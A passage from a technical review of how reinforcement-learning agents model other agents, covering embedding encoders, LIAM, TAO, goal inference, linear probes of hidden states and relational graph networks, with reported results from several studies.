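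These results do not isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer learned by contrastive training, which rewards only telling agents apart, while the averaging encoder also learned to imitate them. Only the transformer received the rewards in each trajectory. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training signals, because imitation makes an embedding record how likely each action is, and those probabilities determine payoffs. The order of events is a less likely explanation. The poker policies take the history of the hand as input, so if the encoders' observations include that history, the sequence of steps adds no information about the policy. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training both encoders with both losses on the same inputs.

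*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a useful control for probing, though its encoders are recurrent. It tests whether a linear probe can identify the opponent from an encoder with random weights. In Kuhn poker, this probe's accuracy stayed near chance, while probes of the trained encoders did well, so nearly all the information the probes could read about the opponent came from training rather than the network's structure.

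Recognising an opponent also proved much easier than exploiting it. In liar's dice, Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to choose a counter-player for each new opponent from a library of 450 agents. Choosing the best counter-player every time would have scored 0.538 per game on average. Always using the best all-round player scored 0.343, choosing with the transformer's embeddings scored 0.351, and choosing with the averaging encoder's embeddings did no better than always using the all-round player.

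### Why not use the agent's weights?

An agent's weights completely determine its policy, but Wang and colleagues found that they were a poor input for predicting its payoffs. When the linear predictor of payoffs against a random opponent used the raw weights, its error was 17% higher than that of guessing the mean in Kuhn poker and 10% higher in Leduc. Compressing the weights with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short vector, reduced the error only to that of guessing the mean. A list of the agent's action probabilities in every situation cut the error by 72% in Kuhn poker and 22% in Leduc.

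Very different weights can produce the same behaviour. The policies that Wang and colleagues studied had 256 units in each hidden layer, and reordering those units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the policy's actions. An encoder that isn't built to ignore this order has to learn that all these lists are equivalent. Wang and colleagues used a simple feed-forward autoencoder, and they note that more specialised architectures might make the approach more feasible.

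### One model for each agent or one for all

A designer who wants to model several agents can train a separate network for each, or a single network that takes an embedding of the agent as an extra input. Grover and colleagues argue for the single network, because separate networks need a lot of data per agent and cannot generalise to new agents. A single network without embeddings would avoid both problems but would predict the same behaviour for every agent.

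*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart et al., 2026) uses both separate and shared opponent networks in a game about reputation. In each round, one agent decides how much to donate to another, who typically receives ten times the amount donated and then publishes a rating of the donor. To work out how its own donations and ratings will affect what others give it later, the ego agent trains small feed-forward networks to predict the other agents' donations and ratings. The separate design has a pair of networks for each opponent, so its number of weights grows in proportion to the number of opponents. The shared design has one pair for all opponents. The paper describes the shared design's size as constant, but each new opponent still adds its own embedding.

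In Lin and colleagues' hardest setting, about half the opponents gave more when reputations were good and the rest never gave anything. With separate networks and two opponents, the ego agent earned 2.225 per interaction, close to the reference value of 2.25. With the shared network and between 4 and 29 opponents, it earned between 1.90 and 2.32. Sharing therefore seems to reduce earnings only slightly here, but they never ran both designs with the same number of opponents, and the training schedules differed. The embeddings also had only two kinds of opponent to distinguish. In another test, all the opponents followed the same rule, so there were no differences for an embedding to capture.

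*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) models 47,864 chess players with a shared network and a "style vector" for each player. The shared network predicted 59.0% of moves correctly on average, against 54.4% for the base model. It came within 1% of the accuracy of networks fine-tuned separately for each player, using roughly 1% of the computation per player.

Adding a player to a shared network can change its predictions about existing players if training updates the shared weights. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) avoids this by freezing an existing chess network and training only one new embedding per player. However, an embedding can only select among ways of playing that the frozen network can already produce.

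## What does memory add to a model of another agent?

Grover and colleagues computed their embeddings from finished recordings of the modelled agent. An ego agent in the middle of a game has less information. It observes its partner from the outside, one moment at a time, and a single moment often reveals little about the partner's goals or ability.

Suppose the partner in the stag game stands between a stag and an apple. A hunter and a gatherer look the same there, and only the partner's route to that cell distinguishes them. If a hunter walks past a nearby apple 80% of the time and a gatherer 20%, then by Bayes' rule each apple the partner passes multiplies the odds in favour of a hunter by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the ego agent starts with even odds, the probability of a hunter is 80% after one apple, 94% after two and 98% after three. The ego agent can infer hidden skill in the same way, since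 one failed attempt at a task may be bad luck but five in a row probably aren't.

For any list of possible types k, the rule is

P(k | history) ∝ P(k) × Πₛ πₖ(aₛ | oₛ),

where πₖ(aₛ | oₛ) is the probability that an agent of type k takes the action aₛ when it observes oₛ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ego agent can keep a running total. With two types, the total is the logarithm of the odds, and every passed apple adds log 4 ≈ 1.39. This update has the recurrent form hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), so a single hidden unit could carry it out. A feed-forward network that receives only the current view starts again from even odds at every step.

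The exact calculation requires knowing every type's policy and what the partner observed. A recurrent network needs neither during play, but it has to learn an approximate update from past games, which isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

How much an opponent's move reveals can also depend on the ego agent's own behaviour. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) uses 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates or defects. One opponent always defects, and the other plays tit-for-tat, which copies the ego agent's previous move. Both defect after the ego agent defects, so their moves differ only after it cooperates. A memory of the opponent's moves alone would therefore be hard to interpret.

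### Reconstructing the partner from the ego agent's own history

LIAM, the method of Papoudakis and colleagues, trains a recurrent encoder for this kind of inference:

1. At each step, the encoder takes the ego agent's current observation and previous action, updates its hidden state and outputs an embedding zₜ.
2. A feed-forward decoder takes zₜ and outputs a reconstruction of the modelled agent's current observation and a probability for each of its possible actions.
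3. The policy takes zₜ and the ego agent's current observation and chooses an action.

The encoder and decoder minimise

L = (1/H) Σₜ [(fₒ(zₜ) − oₜ)² − log fₐ(aₜ | zₜ)],

where H is the length of the episode, oₜ and aₜ are the modelled agent's observation and action, and fₒ and fₐ are the decoder's two outputs. The second term is 0.11 if the decoder gave the action that occurred a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. The modelled agent's data enter only as targets, so once the designer has discarded the decoder, the ego agent can play without them.

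Papoudakis and colleagues trained LIAM with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each of three games, drawing one at random for every episode. In double speaker-listener, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they send each other messages. In level-based foraging, two agents collect food on a 20 × 20 grid, and some food requires both agents. In predator-prey, the ego agent is chased by three predators.

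Two baselines mark the range of plausible returns. The upper baseline is a version of LIAM whose encoder receives the modelled agent's actual observations and actions, even during play. The lower baseline is a recurrent policy trained on reward alone. LIAM's returns were closer to the upper baseline in all three games. LIAM also beat VariBad, whose recurrent encoder learns to predict the ego agent's own next observation and reward.

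The ablations, all in double speaker-listener, suggest that the training target also matters. Papoudakis and colleagues kept the encoder but made the decoder reconstruct the ego agent's own next observation and action, and this variant had the lowest returns of all. Removing either the observations or the actions from the encoder's input also lowered returns. The ego agent's actions include its messages, and the partner's reactions are hard to interpret without them.

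All these baselines are recurrent, so the comparisons show how training affects a memory, but not what memory contributes by itself. The changes in LIAM's predictions within an episode are better evidence of that contribution. In double speaker-listener, Papoudakis and colleagues read the ego agent's own colour from the decoder's reconstruction of what the partner sees. After ten steps, the decoder identified both this colour and the partner's action with over 90% accuracy. In one episode, its values for the three colours all started near 0.3, as expected with no evidence. By step 7 the value for blue was the highest, and the ego agent headed for the blue landmark, although its colour was red. After the ego agent had sent several more messages and observed the partner's reactions, the reconstruction changed and the agent turned towards the correct landmark.

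LIAM works only if the modelled agent's actions affect what the ego agent observes. Otherwise, the embedding can only describe an average partner. Papoudakis and colleagues also expect problems with images, because a reconstruction loss gives every pixel equal weight, including the many unrelated to the partner.

LIAM's target is not the best in every game either. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared several opponent models using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. LIAM was one of the two best in Kuhn poker, where a hand lasts two or three steps, but it fell behind in foraging and predator-prey. A model trained to predict future states did well in foraging, but in one version of predator-prey it scored lower than a feed-forward agent with no opponent model. The paper's own system, MIX, uses four recurrent encoders to predict the opponent's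 actions, its observations, future states and the ego agent's future rewards, and learns how much weight to give each encoder. Each encoder on its own did poorly in at least one game. MIX broadly matched or beat the other methods, but the feed-forward baseline had neither an opponent model nor memory, so MIX's lead over it combines the effects of memory and training.

### What the variational form changes

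LIAM's encoder outputs a single vector. In an earlier design, Papoudakis and Albrecht used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the embedding. The network draws the embedding at random from these normal distributions and passes it to the decoder. Training maximises

E[log p(partner's actions | z)] − β × KL,

where the first term measures how well the decoder predicts the actions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the weight of this penalty. For one number in the embedding, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which conveys nothing about the partner, and about 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The encoder can thus express uncertainty by widening its distributions, and the penalty discourages it from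 encoding details that barely improve the predictions.

The decoder also had a different task, which was to predict only the partner's action, given the embedding and the partner's true observation. The embedding therefore had to encode the partner's policy, whereas LIAM's embedding must also convey where the partner is and what it can see.

Papoudakis and Albrecht trained two versions against five opponents in each of four games and tested them on five others. The version whose encoder received the opponent's own data scored higher against familiar opponents in every game. But in the two games that involve messages, it overfitted and did poorly against new opponents. The version limited to the ego agent's own data seems to have transferred better in those two games, but the versions also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the difference may not come from the encoder's input.

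They also estimated how much information each embedding held about the opponent's identity, where the maximum for five opponents is 1.61. At the end of a predator-prey episode, the local version reached 1.39 and the version with the opponent's data reached 0.85. In double speaker-listener, the local version reached 0.70 and the version with the opponent's data reached 0.86. These values did not rise and fall with the returns.

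When Papoudakis and colleagues later built a variational version of LIAM, it had lower returns than the plain version in double speaker-listener. They think the KL penalty restricted the embedding too much, although changing the penalty's weight did not help much. *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared LIAM with MeLIBA, a variational model that predicts only actions, in two competitive games and with two sets of opponents. LIAM had the higher average return in nine of twelve comparisons. So far, expressing uncertainty has not made up for the information lost to the penalty, but LIAM and MeLIBA also differ in what they predict.

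### The other agent as a copy of oneself

The methods so far learn a separate model of the partner. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the ego agent's own policy network f, with weights θ. To act, the ego agent computes

f(s_self, g_self, ĝ_other; θ),

where s_self is the state from its own position, g_self is its goal, and ĝ_other is its estimate of the other agent's goal. To model the other agent, it runs the same network with the positions and goals exchanged:

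f(s_other, ĝ_other, g_self; θ).

The output gives the probability that the ego agent would take each action if it were in the other's place with that goal. After observing the other agent's action, the ego agent keeps θ fixed and adjusts ĝ_other by gradient descent to make that action more probable, usually with ten updates per step. The estimate starts uniform over the possible goals and carries over from step to step, so it serves as a memory alongside the network's LSTM. Like the Bayesian calculation, this method scores each goal by how well it explains the other's actions, but it searches for a single best-fitting goal instead of tracking a probability for each.

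In the Coin game, each of two agents has a secret colour, and the grid also holds coins of a third colour. Both agents receive the sum of the squared coin counts for their two colours, minus the squared count for the third. If they collect three, three and one, each receives 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. Agents that inferred the other's goal picked up significantly more coins of the other's colour than of the third. Two baselines that learned to predict the other's next action were right about half the time, but they picked up the other's colour and the third colour equally often.

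In the Recipe game, where two agents compete for ingredients, the agent using the method won about 75–80% of games against the baselines. Its advantage was smaller in the Door game, where one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. Across the three games, the ego agent settled on the correct goal and kept it to the end in about 60–80% of episodes.

The method needs no extra weights and no access to the other agent's goals, though the repeated gradient steps make training slower. Its inductive bias is that the other agent would act as the ego agent would if it had the same goal, or, as *Machine Theory of Mind* puts it, that others are "functionally identical to oneself". Suppose a gatherer in the stag game turns away from an apple because it tends to keep its distance from other agents. If the ego agent would leave that apple only to hunt, its estimate of the gatherer's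 goal shifts towards "hunter". A clumsy partner can cause the same mistake.

The other agent doesn't have to match the ego agent exactly. The opponents in the Recipe game did not infer goals, but they had learned to collect the same recipes in preliminary training. In the Door game, the method works only because every agent learns both roles. An ego agent that had only walked through doors could not usefully predict the actions of a partner at the switches. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners with other action spaces, rewards or strategies to future work. The designer also has to list the possible goals in advance, and the ego agent needs access to the other agent's observations, which was simple here because both observed the whole grid.

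### Transformers as memory

Wallace and colleagues' TransAM replaces LIAM's recurrent encoder with a four-layer transformer. It represents the ego agent's reward, action and observation as separate vectors at every step. Like LIAM's decoder, its decoder reconstructs the other agents' observations and actions.

In a comparison over four games, TransAM and LIAM earned similar returns. TransAM predicted the other agents' actions better overall, though it did poorly in foraging. Attention may not be the only reason for its better predictions, because TransAM also receives the ego agent's rewards and LIAM does not.

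Wallace and colleagues tested how much the form of the input matters in cooperative navigation, where three agents spread out over three landmarks. The full system predicted 85.72% of actions correctly. When they merged reward, action and observation into one vector per step, accuracy fell to 78.68%, although the transformer still attended over the same past. Averaging the vectors from all recent steps, instead of using the latest one, reduced accuracy to 61.67%. An average may describe the partner's general habits, but the partner's next action also depends on where it is now. The full system's return of −48.76 was only slightly higher than the variants'.

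Transformer Against Opponent (TAO), by Jing and colleagues, goes further by adapting to an opponent over many episodes without changing any weights. It learns entirely from recorded games. A transformer encoder first learns to imitate each opponent and to tell opponents apart, much as Grover and colleagues' encoder did. Another transformer then receives embedded fragments of an opponent's games and learns to output the actions of a player trained to beat that opponent. During play, TAO gets new evidence only from a window of the opponent's most recent episodes, an approach called in-context learning. Unlike LIAM and TransAM, TAO needs the opponent's own observations, actions and rewards during play.

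Jing and colleagues proved that TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling under certain assumptions, one of which is that the trained network correctly reproduces the distribution of its training data. Posterior sampling draws an opponent type at random according to its current probability and plays the best response to it. With the 94% from the stag example, the ego agent would treat its partner as a hunter 94% of the time. Their guarantee that TAO comes to recognise the opponent covers only opponents from the training set, so evidence on new opponents has to come from experiments.

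They tested TAO in a soccer game and in Particleworld Adversary, a three-player game with continuous movement, against opponents that switched policy every 50 episodes without notice. The table gives average returns against opponents absent from training. Prompt-DT is a transformer that adapts using only the ego agent's data.

| Method | Soccer, first set | Soccer, second set | Particleworld, first set | Particleworld, second set |
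|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.55 | 0.65 | 109.5 | 39.2 |
| TAO without the first stage | 0.52 | 0.42 | 81.5 | 31.2 |
| LIAM | 0.47 | 0.47 | 60.5 | 17.1 |
| MeLIBA | 0.41 | 0.42 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.36 | 0.20 | −10.1 | 25.0 |

Jing and colleagues gave every method, including LIAM, the same neural architecture, so TAO's lead must come from its training and the information it uses. The results therefore don't show that attention is better than recurrence. Skipping the first stage of training lowered the return in every column, and in the second soccer set it put TAO below LIAM. Of the two losses in that stage, the one that separates opponents contributed more. *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later combined in-context learning with search, in which the ego agent simulates possible continuations before it acts.

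### Does a longer memory help?

*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes another transformer that adapts to opponents in context. The paper states that the transformer's ability to model opponents depends largely on context length. A longer context lets it model more opponents but makes the network larger and increases the compute needed for training.

The evidence from cooperative games is less encouraging. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, used a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. They trained transformers on about 150 million steps of play with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning, then tested them with teammates that followed hand-written rules. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer to imitate the whole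 course of another agent's learning, so that it might keep improving within its context. On familiar kitchen layouts it averaged 8.1 points, compared with 7.4 for an agent acting at random in its place. On new layouts it averaged 2.6, and the random agent averaged 8.0. The transformers showed almost no sign of adapting to their teammates, since returns stayed flat over the episodes.

Extending the context from 250 to 2,000 steps (two and a half episodes to twenty) brought no consistent gain, and extending it to 10,000 steps helped only in some settings. Larger networks brought modest improvements, but the returns stayed flat. Adding the teammate's actions to the input raised Algorithm Distillation's average from −7.9 to −3.6 on one difficult layout but made little difference on two others.

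Jing and colleagues also replaced the transformer with a GRU and kept the training method the same, so their comparison tests attention against recurrence more cleanly than the one between TransAM and LIAM. On two familiar layouts, the GRU scored −6.5 and 6.0, against the transformer's −7.9 and 5.5. On two new layouts, the GRU scored 4.7 and 0.5, against the transformer's 4.4 and 0.8. These differences are small compared with the variation between teammates.

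The game limits how much any memory could have helped. On four of the six familiar layouts, the most capable teammates earned 40 points with either of the two main trained methods and at least 35 with the random agent, while the two least capable families of teammates earned nothing with either trained method. Even an ego agent that identified its teammate perfectly might have scored little better there. The two widest layouts are more informative, because scores on them varied more with the ego agent's behaviour. On one of these, Algorithm Distillation scored −18.0 with the least capable teammates, while the random agent scored 0, so the trained agent was hindering its teammates.

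## Do agents come to model their partners without being trained to?

LIAM's encoder learned to represent a partner because its training target was the partner's observations and actions. Mon-Williams and colleagues instead trained a plain GRU agent on task reward alone, then searched its hidden state for information about its partners.

### Giving a new partner the right job

The game was Overcooked, played in kitchens of at most five by five cells. It had two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had to wait a fixed number of steps between actions, between one and nine in training, and the wait could differ between the two subtasks. With six possible waits per subtask, there were 36 kinds of partner. The ego agent could not see which kind it had, but it could use an extra action to set the partner's current subtask. A partner that waits one step when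 serving and nine when adding ingredients should serve, so an ego agent that works this out early can deliver more soup.

Mon-Williams and colleagues had to tune the game before knowing about the partner was useful. The ego agent waited two steps between actions. When they made it faster, it learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner's abilities, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn a good policy. It earned rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps such as putting onions in the pot.

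They compared this agent with a feed-forward agent and with a GRU agent that had trained with only one partner. The test partners' waits came from a different list, which shared two values with the training list. Across five kitchens, the GRU agent with varied training partners earned more than the other two agents. Its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at.

Memory was therefore necessary but not sufficient, since the single-partner agent had the same GRU. An agent that always works with the same partner can build that partner's speeds into its policy, so it never has to infer them. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, also stress the variety of partners. They trained sequence models against many different co-players, and the agents learned to find a good response to each one within an episode.

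Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the training five times for each kitchen and type of agent and kept the run with the highest return, so their results show what training on reward can produce but not how reliably.

### Reading a partner's skill from the hidden state

For the probes, they added a GRU agent that trained with many partners but could not choose the partners' subtasks. Its partner changed subtask by itself, apparently halfway through each episode, so the agent could observe both skills. They then trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each subtask from the hidden states of the three GRU agents.

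At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Probe accuracy rose for all three agents as the episode went on. It was highest for the agent that had varied partners and could control their work, lower for the single-partner agent, and lowest for the agent without control.

Surprisingly, the agent without control came last, even though it had met many partners in training and the single-partner agent had met only one. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that influence creates the pressure to model a partner. The ego agent gains less from remembering that its partner serves quickly if it cannot act on that knowledge.

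The results could also differ because the three networks received different evidence, since each agent generated its own episodes. Until its partner changed subtask, the agent without control had seen nothing of the partner's other skill, so no probe could have read that skill from its hidden state. Running all three networks on the same recorded observations would separate the effect of memory from that of evidence.

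The probes also had an advantage over the policy, because each probe received the average of all hidden states so far, while the policy acts on the current one. If a hidden unit is active only when the partner moves, its value at a single step reveals almost nothing about speed, but its average over a hundred steps gives the partner's rate of movement. A probe could therefore read speed from these averages even in a network without memory. The GRU's success in assigning the work is better evidence that it retained information about its partner's skill.

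### New partners in mid-episode and blind agents

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 600 steps. In half of them, a different partner took over at an unpredictable moment. In the test, a partner that was fast at serving always replaced one that was fast with ingredients at step 300. Soup production rose again after the change in all three kitchens they tested. The agent mostly assigned ingredients before the change and serving afterwards. Its hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes with the second kind of partner throughout. The agent could therefore still change its division of labour after the first few steps, although it had practised such changes in training.

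The most extreme test used "blind" agents, which received only their own position, their own orientation and the object they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and differed in how often they acted at random. A blind agent could infer its partner's competence only indirectly, for example from whether there was soup to collect when it reached the pot.

| Blind agent | Soups per episode |
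|---|---|
| GRU, varied training partners | 9.43 |
| GRU, one training partner | 5.8 |
| Feed-forward | 1.08 |

The feed-forward agent's low score provides little evidence about partner modelling, because a blind agent without memory also cannot keep track of what is in the pot and would do badly with any partner. The gap between the two GRU agents is more informative, because both have memory. But Mon-Williams and colleagues report no probes of the blind agents, so performance is the only evidence that these agents represent their partners. The representation could also be very coarse. Three of the six test partners acted at random at most 10% of the time and the other three at least 90%, so the agents would only have needed to tell good partners from bad ones.

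The blind agents could not assign subtasks either, so if they did adapt to each partner's competence, they must have done so by changing their own share of the work. That would mean knowing a partner's skill can be useful even to an agent that cannot control the partner.

### Goals in a network without memory

Seven years earlier, in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) had looked for representations of other agents' goals in feed-forward networks. They used MADDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for several agents that learn together, to train three agents to play a cooperative navigation game. The agents have to cover three landmarks, and no rule assigns each agent a landmark. Each agent observed its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its policy network had two hidden layers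 of 128 units.

Separate linear probes for each of the 25 time steps predicted which landmark another agent would be covering at the end. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, and were above chance from the first step. Probes on the second hidden layer and on the raw observation were less accurate, and those on the network's output were close to chance.

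This goal, unlike a cook's waiting time in Overcooked, can be guessed from a single view, because another agent's position is a clue to where it is going.

The goals may also be simpler than "intentions" implies. If agents usually go to the nearest free landmark, the probe only has to identify which landmark is nearest. A linear probe has trouble doing this from the observation because distance is not a linear function of coordinates, but a layer of nonlinear units can make distance easier to read. Probing an untrained network would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the nonlinearity and how much from training, but Matiisen and colleagues did not do this.

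Matiisen and colleagues measured the accuracies above on agents from a modified training scheme, because ordinary MADDPG produced agents with fixed habits. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks. A probe could predict that choice almost perfectly by always giving the same answer.

To measure how the agents' habits affected performance, researchers paired one trained agent with two scripted agents that always went to the same two landmarks. The trained agent only had to go to the remaining landmark. Agent 3 completed the team's task in 78% of episodes when that was landmark 3, but in only 5% when it was landmark 1 and 2% when it was landmark 2. Three trained agents together had succeeded in 48% of episodes.

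The modified scheme shuffles the order of the agents in every episode, so an agent can no longer learn that whichever agent is listed second always goes to landmark 1. With shuffling, teams did about as well with scripted partners as with trained ones. Giving all three agents the same policy network also improved results with scripted partners, but it made trained teams much worse. Training each agent against several versions of its partners, which the inventors of MADDPG had recommended, helped trained teams but did not close the gap between results with trained and scripted partners. All the versions came from the same kind of training, and perhaps none behaved like the scripted agents.

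### How much a probe can show

An accuracy of 60% means little until one knows what a probe could achieve without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

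A probe score of 0.6 gives U = 0.25 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but U = 0.83 if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7.

Garg recalculated several well-known results in this way. One concerns a network trained on moves in Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74, while a classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored flips reached 0.80. When the probe distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, it reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, so the network tracked flips in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

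*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. According to Garg, these probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted short sequences in the text reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

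Mon-Williams and colleagues used random numbers as a baseline, which gives chance accuracy, and this is lower than a floor in Garg's sense. A slow partner stands still in more frames, so a probe given the ego agent's averaged observations might also estimate the partner's speed. The single-partner agent is a rough substitute for a floor. Training gave it no reason to distinguish partners, but probes could still read their speeds from its hidden state to some extent. The evidence for learned partner modelling is how much more accurate the probes were on the agent trained with varied partners.

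The single-partner agent also illustrates that a network can hold information without using it. Probes recovered more about partners' skills from its hidden state than from that of the agent without control, yet it was worse at assigning partners to their better subtask than the agent with varied partners. The drop between the two hidden layers in the landmark game is similarly ambiguous, because the network may have used the other agents' goals to choose its own landmark and then discarded them, or may never have used them.

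### Changing the hidden state

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that had learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had no component for simulating the game. The researchers wrote different information into its hidden state and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

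1. They trained linear probes to read, for every square of the board, whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Other probes read whether and in which direction it would push a box off the square. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself.
2. They decoded the whole board at successive moments and watched connected routes take shape, some growing forward from boxes and others backward from targets.
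3. They changed the routes. The network stores a vector g of 32 numbers for each square in each layer, and the probe has a weight vector w for each answer, such as "never steps here". They replaced g with g + w.

For the last step, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates.

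| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

General damage may explain part of the loss when Petran and Edelkamp blanked out their opponent forecast, but it would not make an agent solve a puzzle by one particular detour. The random vectors are still a necessary control, since their success rate was often about 30%.

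The nearest equivalent for partners is a study of mice and artificial agents, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of recurrent agents to reach targets on their own sides of a barrier within two steps of each other. The reward was 4 for each success, −0.5 for each miss and −0.1 for each step. Some hidden units were most active when the agent was close to its target and the partner was still far away ("hold" units). Others were most active when both were close ("proceed" units).

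Removing either the proceed units or the hold units sharply reduced successes, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. Without the proceed units, agents made 73% fewer attempts. Without the hold units, they tried about as often as before but missed more because they no longer waited for the partner. It is hard to explain these different effects as general damage to the network.

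These units combine the agent's own position with the partner's current position, which the agent can see. They do not represent a lasting trait that the agent has to infer, such as skill. Removing them shows only that the agent needs them, whereas Bush and colleagues showed that new content leads to the corresponding new behaviour. *Learning to work with others*, a dissertation on the same task, reports that in agents with two attention heads, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, without being instructed to. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with one head or with a convolutional network.

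*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a method close to that of Bush and colleagues to language models. It takes the average internal vectors for two groups of users and adds the difference between them to the model's activations, with a random baseline for comparison. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) changes the prompt instead. Language models playing a game chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when they relied on their own estimate of a quantity needed to predict the opponent, and in 52 when the prompt supplied the true value. The models could evidently use correct information, but this result does not show which internal vectors they normally rely on.

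Nobody appears to have edited a reward-trained agent's estimate of its partner's skill. In the Overcooked experiment, a researcher could add a probe's vector for "fast at serving" to the GRU's hidden state and check whether the ego agent sends its partner to serve. Because the GRU recomputes its state at every step, new evidence could quickly erase the change, so the researcher might have to add the vector repeatedly.

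Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which the ego agent starts an episode with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner. Faster adaptation would suggest that the state carries useful information, though that information might be about the kitchen and not the partner. A stronger test would use the state from an episode with a different partner in the same kitchen. If the ego agent then began by giving the new partner the subtask the old partner did best, its policy would have to be using stored information about the old partner.

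## How does a relational graph network model other agents, and does it predict them better?

The GRU agents in the Overcooked experiments stored whatever they had learned about a partner in a single hidden vector, and researchers needed a probe to find it. A graph network has a separate vector for each agent, object and connection between them, so a researcher who wants to know how a stag affects a partner can start with the vector for the connection between the two.

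Tacchetti and colleagues used this property in their relational forward model. At every time step, the model takes in the state of a game and predicts each agent's next action. The researchers compared its predictions with those of other networks, studied its messages to find out what influenced the agents, and then built the model into agents that were still learning.

### One pass through a graph network

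The input is a graph in which node i has a vector vᵢ and edge k has a vector eₖ. A global vector u holds facts about the whole scene, such as the score in a football match. Each edge has a direction, from a sender s to a receiver r. One pass through the network updates the edges, then the nodes, then the global vector:

1. Each edge computes a message from its own vector, the vectors of its two nodes and the global vector: eₖ′ = φᵉ(eₖ, vᵣ, vₛ, u).
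2. Each node adds up the messages that arrive at it, and combines the sum with its own vector and the global vector: vᵢ′ = φᵛ(Σ eₖ′, vᵢ, u).
3. The global vector changes according to the sum of all the messages and the sum of all the nodes: u′ = φᵘ(Σ eₖ′, Σ vᵢ′, u).

Here φᵉ, φᵛ and φᵘ are three small neural networks. The output is a graph with the same nodes and edges as the input, so a designer can feed it into another graph network.

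In the stag game, two agents, three stags and twelve apples make 17 nodes. Each node's vector gives its position, its type, whether it has been collected, and its last action, with zeros for anything that doesn't apply, such as an apple's last action. Only agents receive messages, since the model doesn't have to predict what stags and apples do. Each agent receives messages from the other 16 nodes, so the graph has 32 edges. With four agents there would be 72. The edges start with no attributes.

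Suppose the arena is a single row and training has produced very simple functions. The partner is in column 4 and last moved right. A stag is in column 6, an apple in column 3 and the ego agent in column 7. Each message is two numbers, a pull to the right and a pull to the left. The strength of the pull is b × (5 − distance), where b is 2 for a stag, 1 for an apple or an agent, and 0 for anything already collected.

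| Sender | Strength of the pull | Message (right, left) |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 | (6, 0) |
| Apple | 1 × (5 − 1) = 4 | (0, 4) |
| Ego agent | 1 × (5 − 3) = 2 | (2, 0) |

If we leave out the other 13 senders, the messages add up to (8, 4). Suppose the node function halves this sum and adds 1 in the direction of the partner's last move, which gives scores of (5, 2). An output layer converts the two scores into probabilities by comparing their exponentials, so the predicted probability that the partner moves right is e⁵/(e⁵ + e²) = 95%. If someone had already collected the stag, its message would be (0, 0), the sum would be (2, 4) and the scores would be (2, 2), so the probability would drop to 50%. In the real model, each message is a vector of dozens of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what they mean.

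### Encoder, memory and decoder

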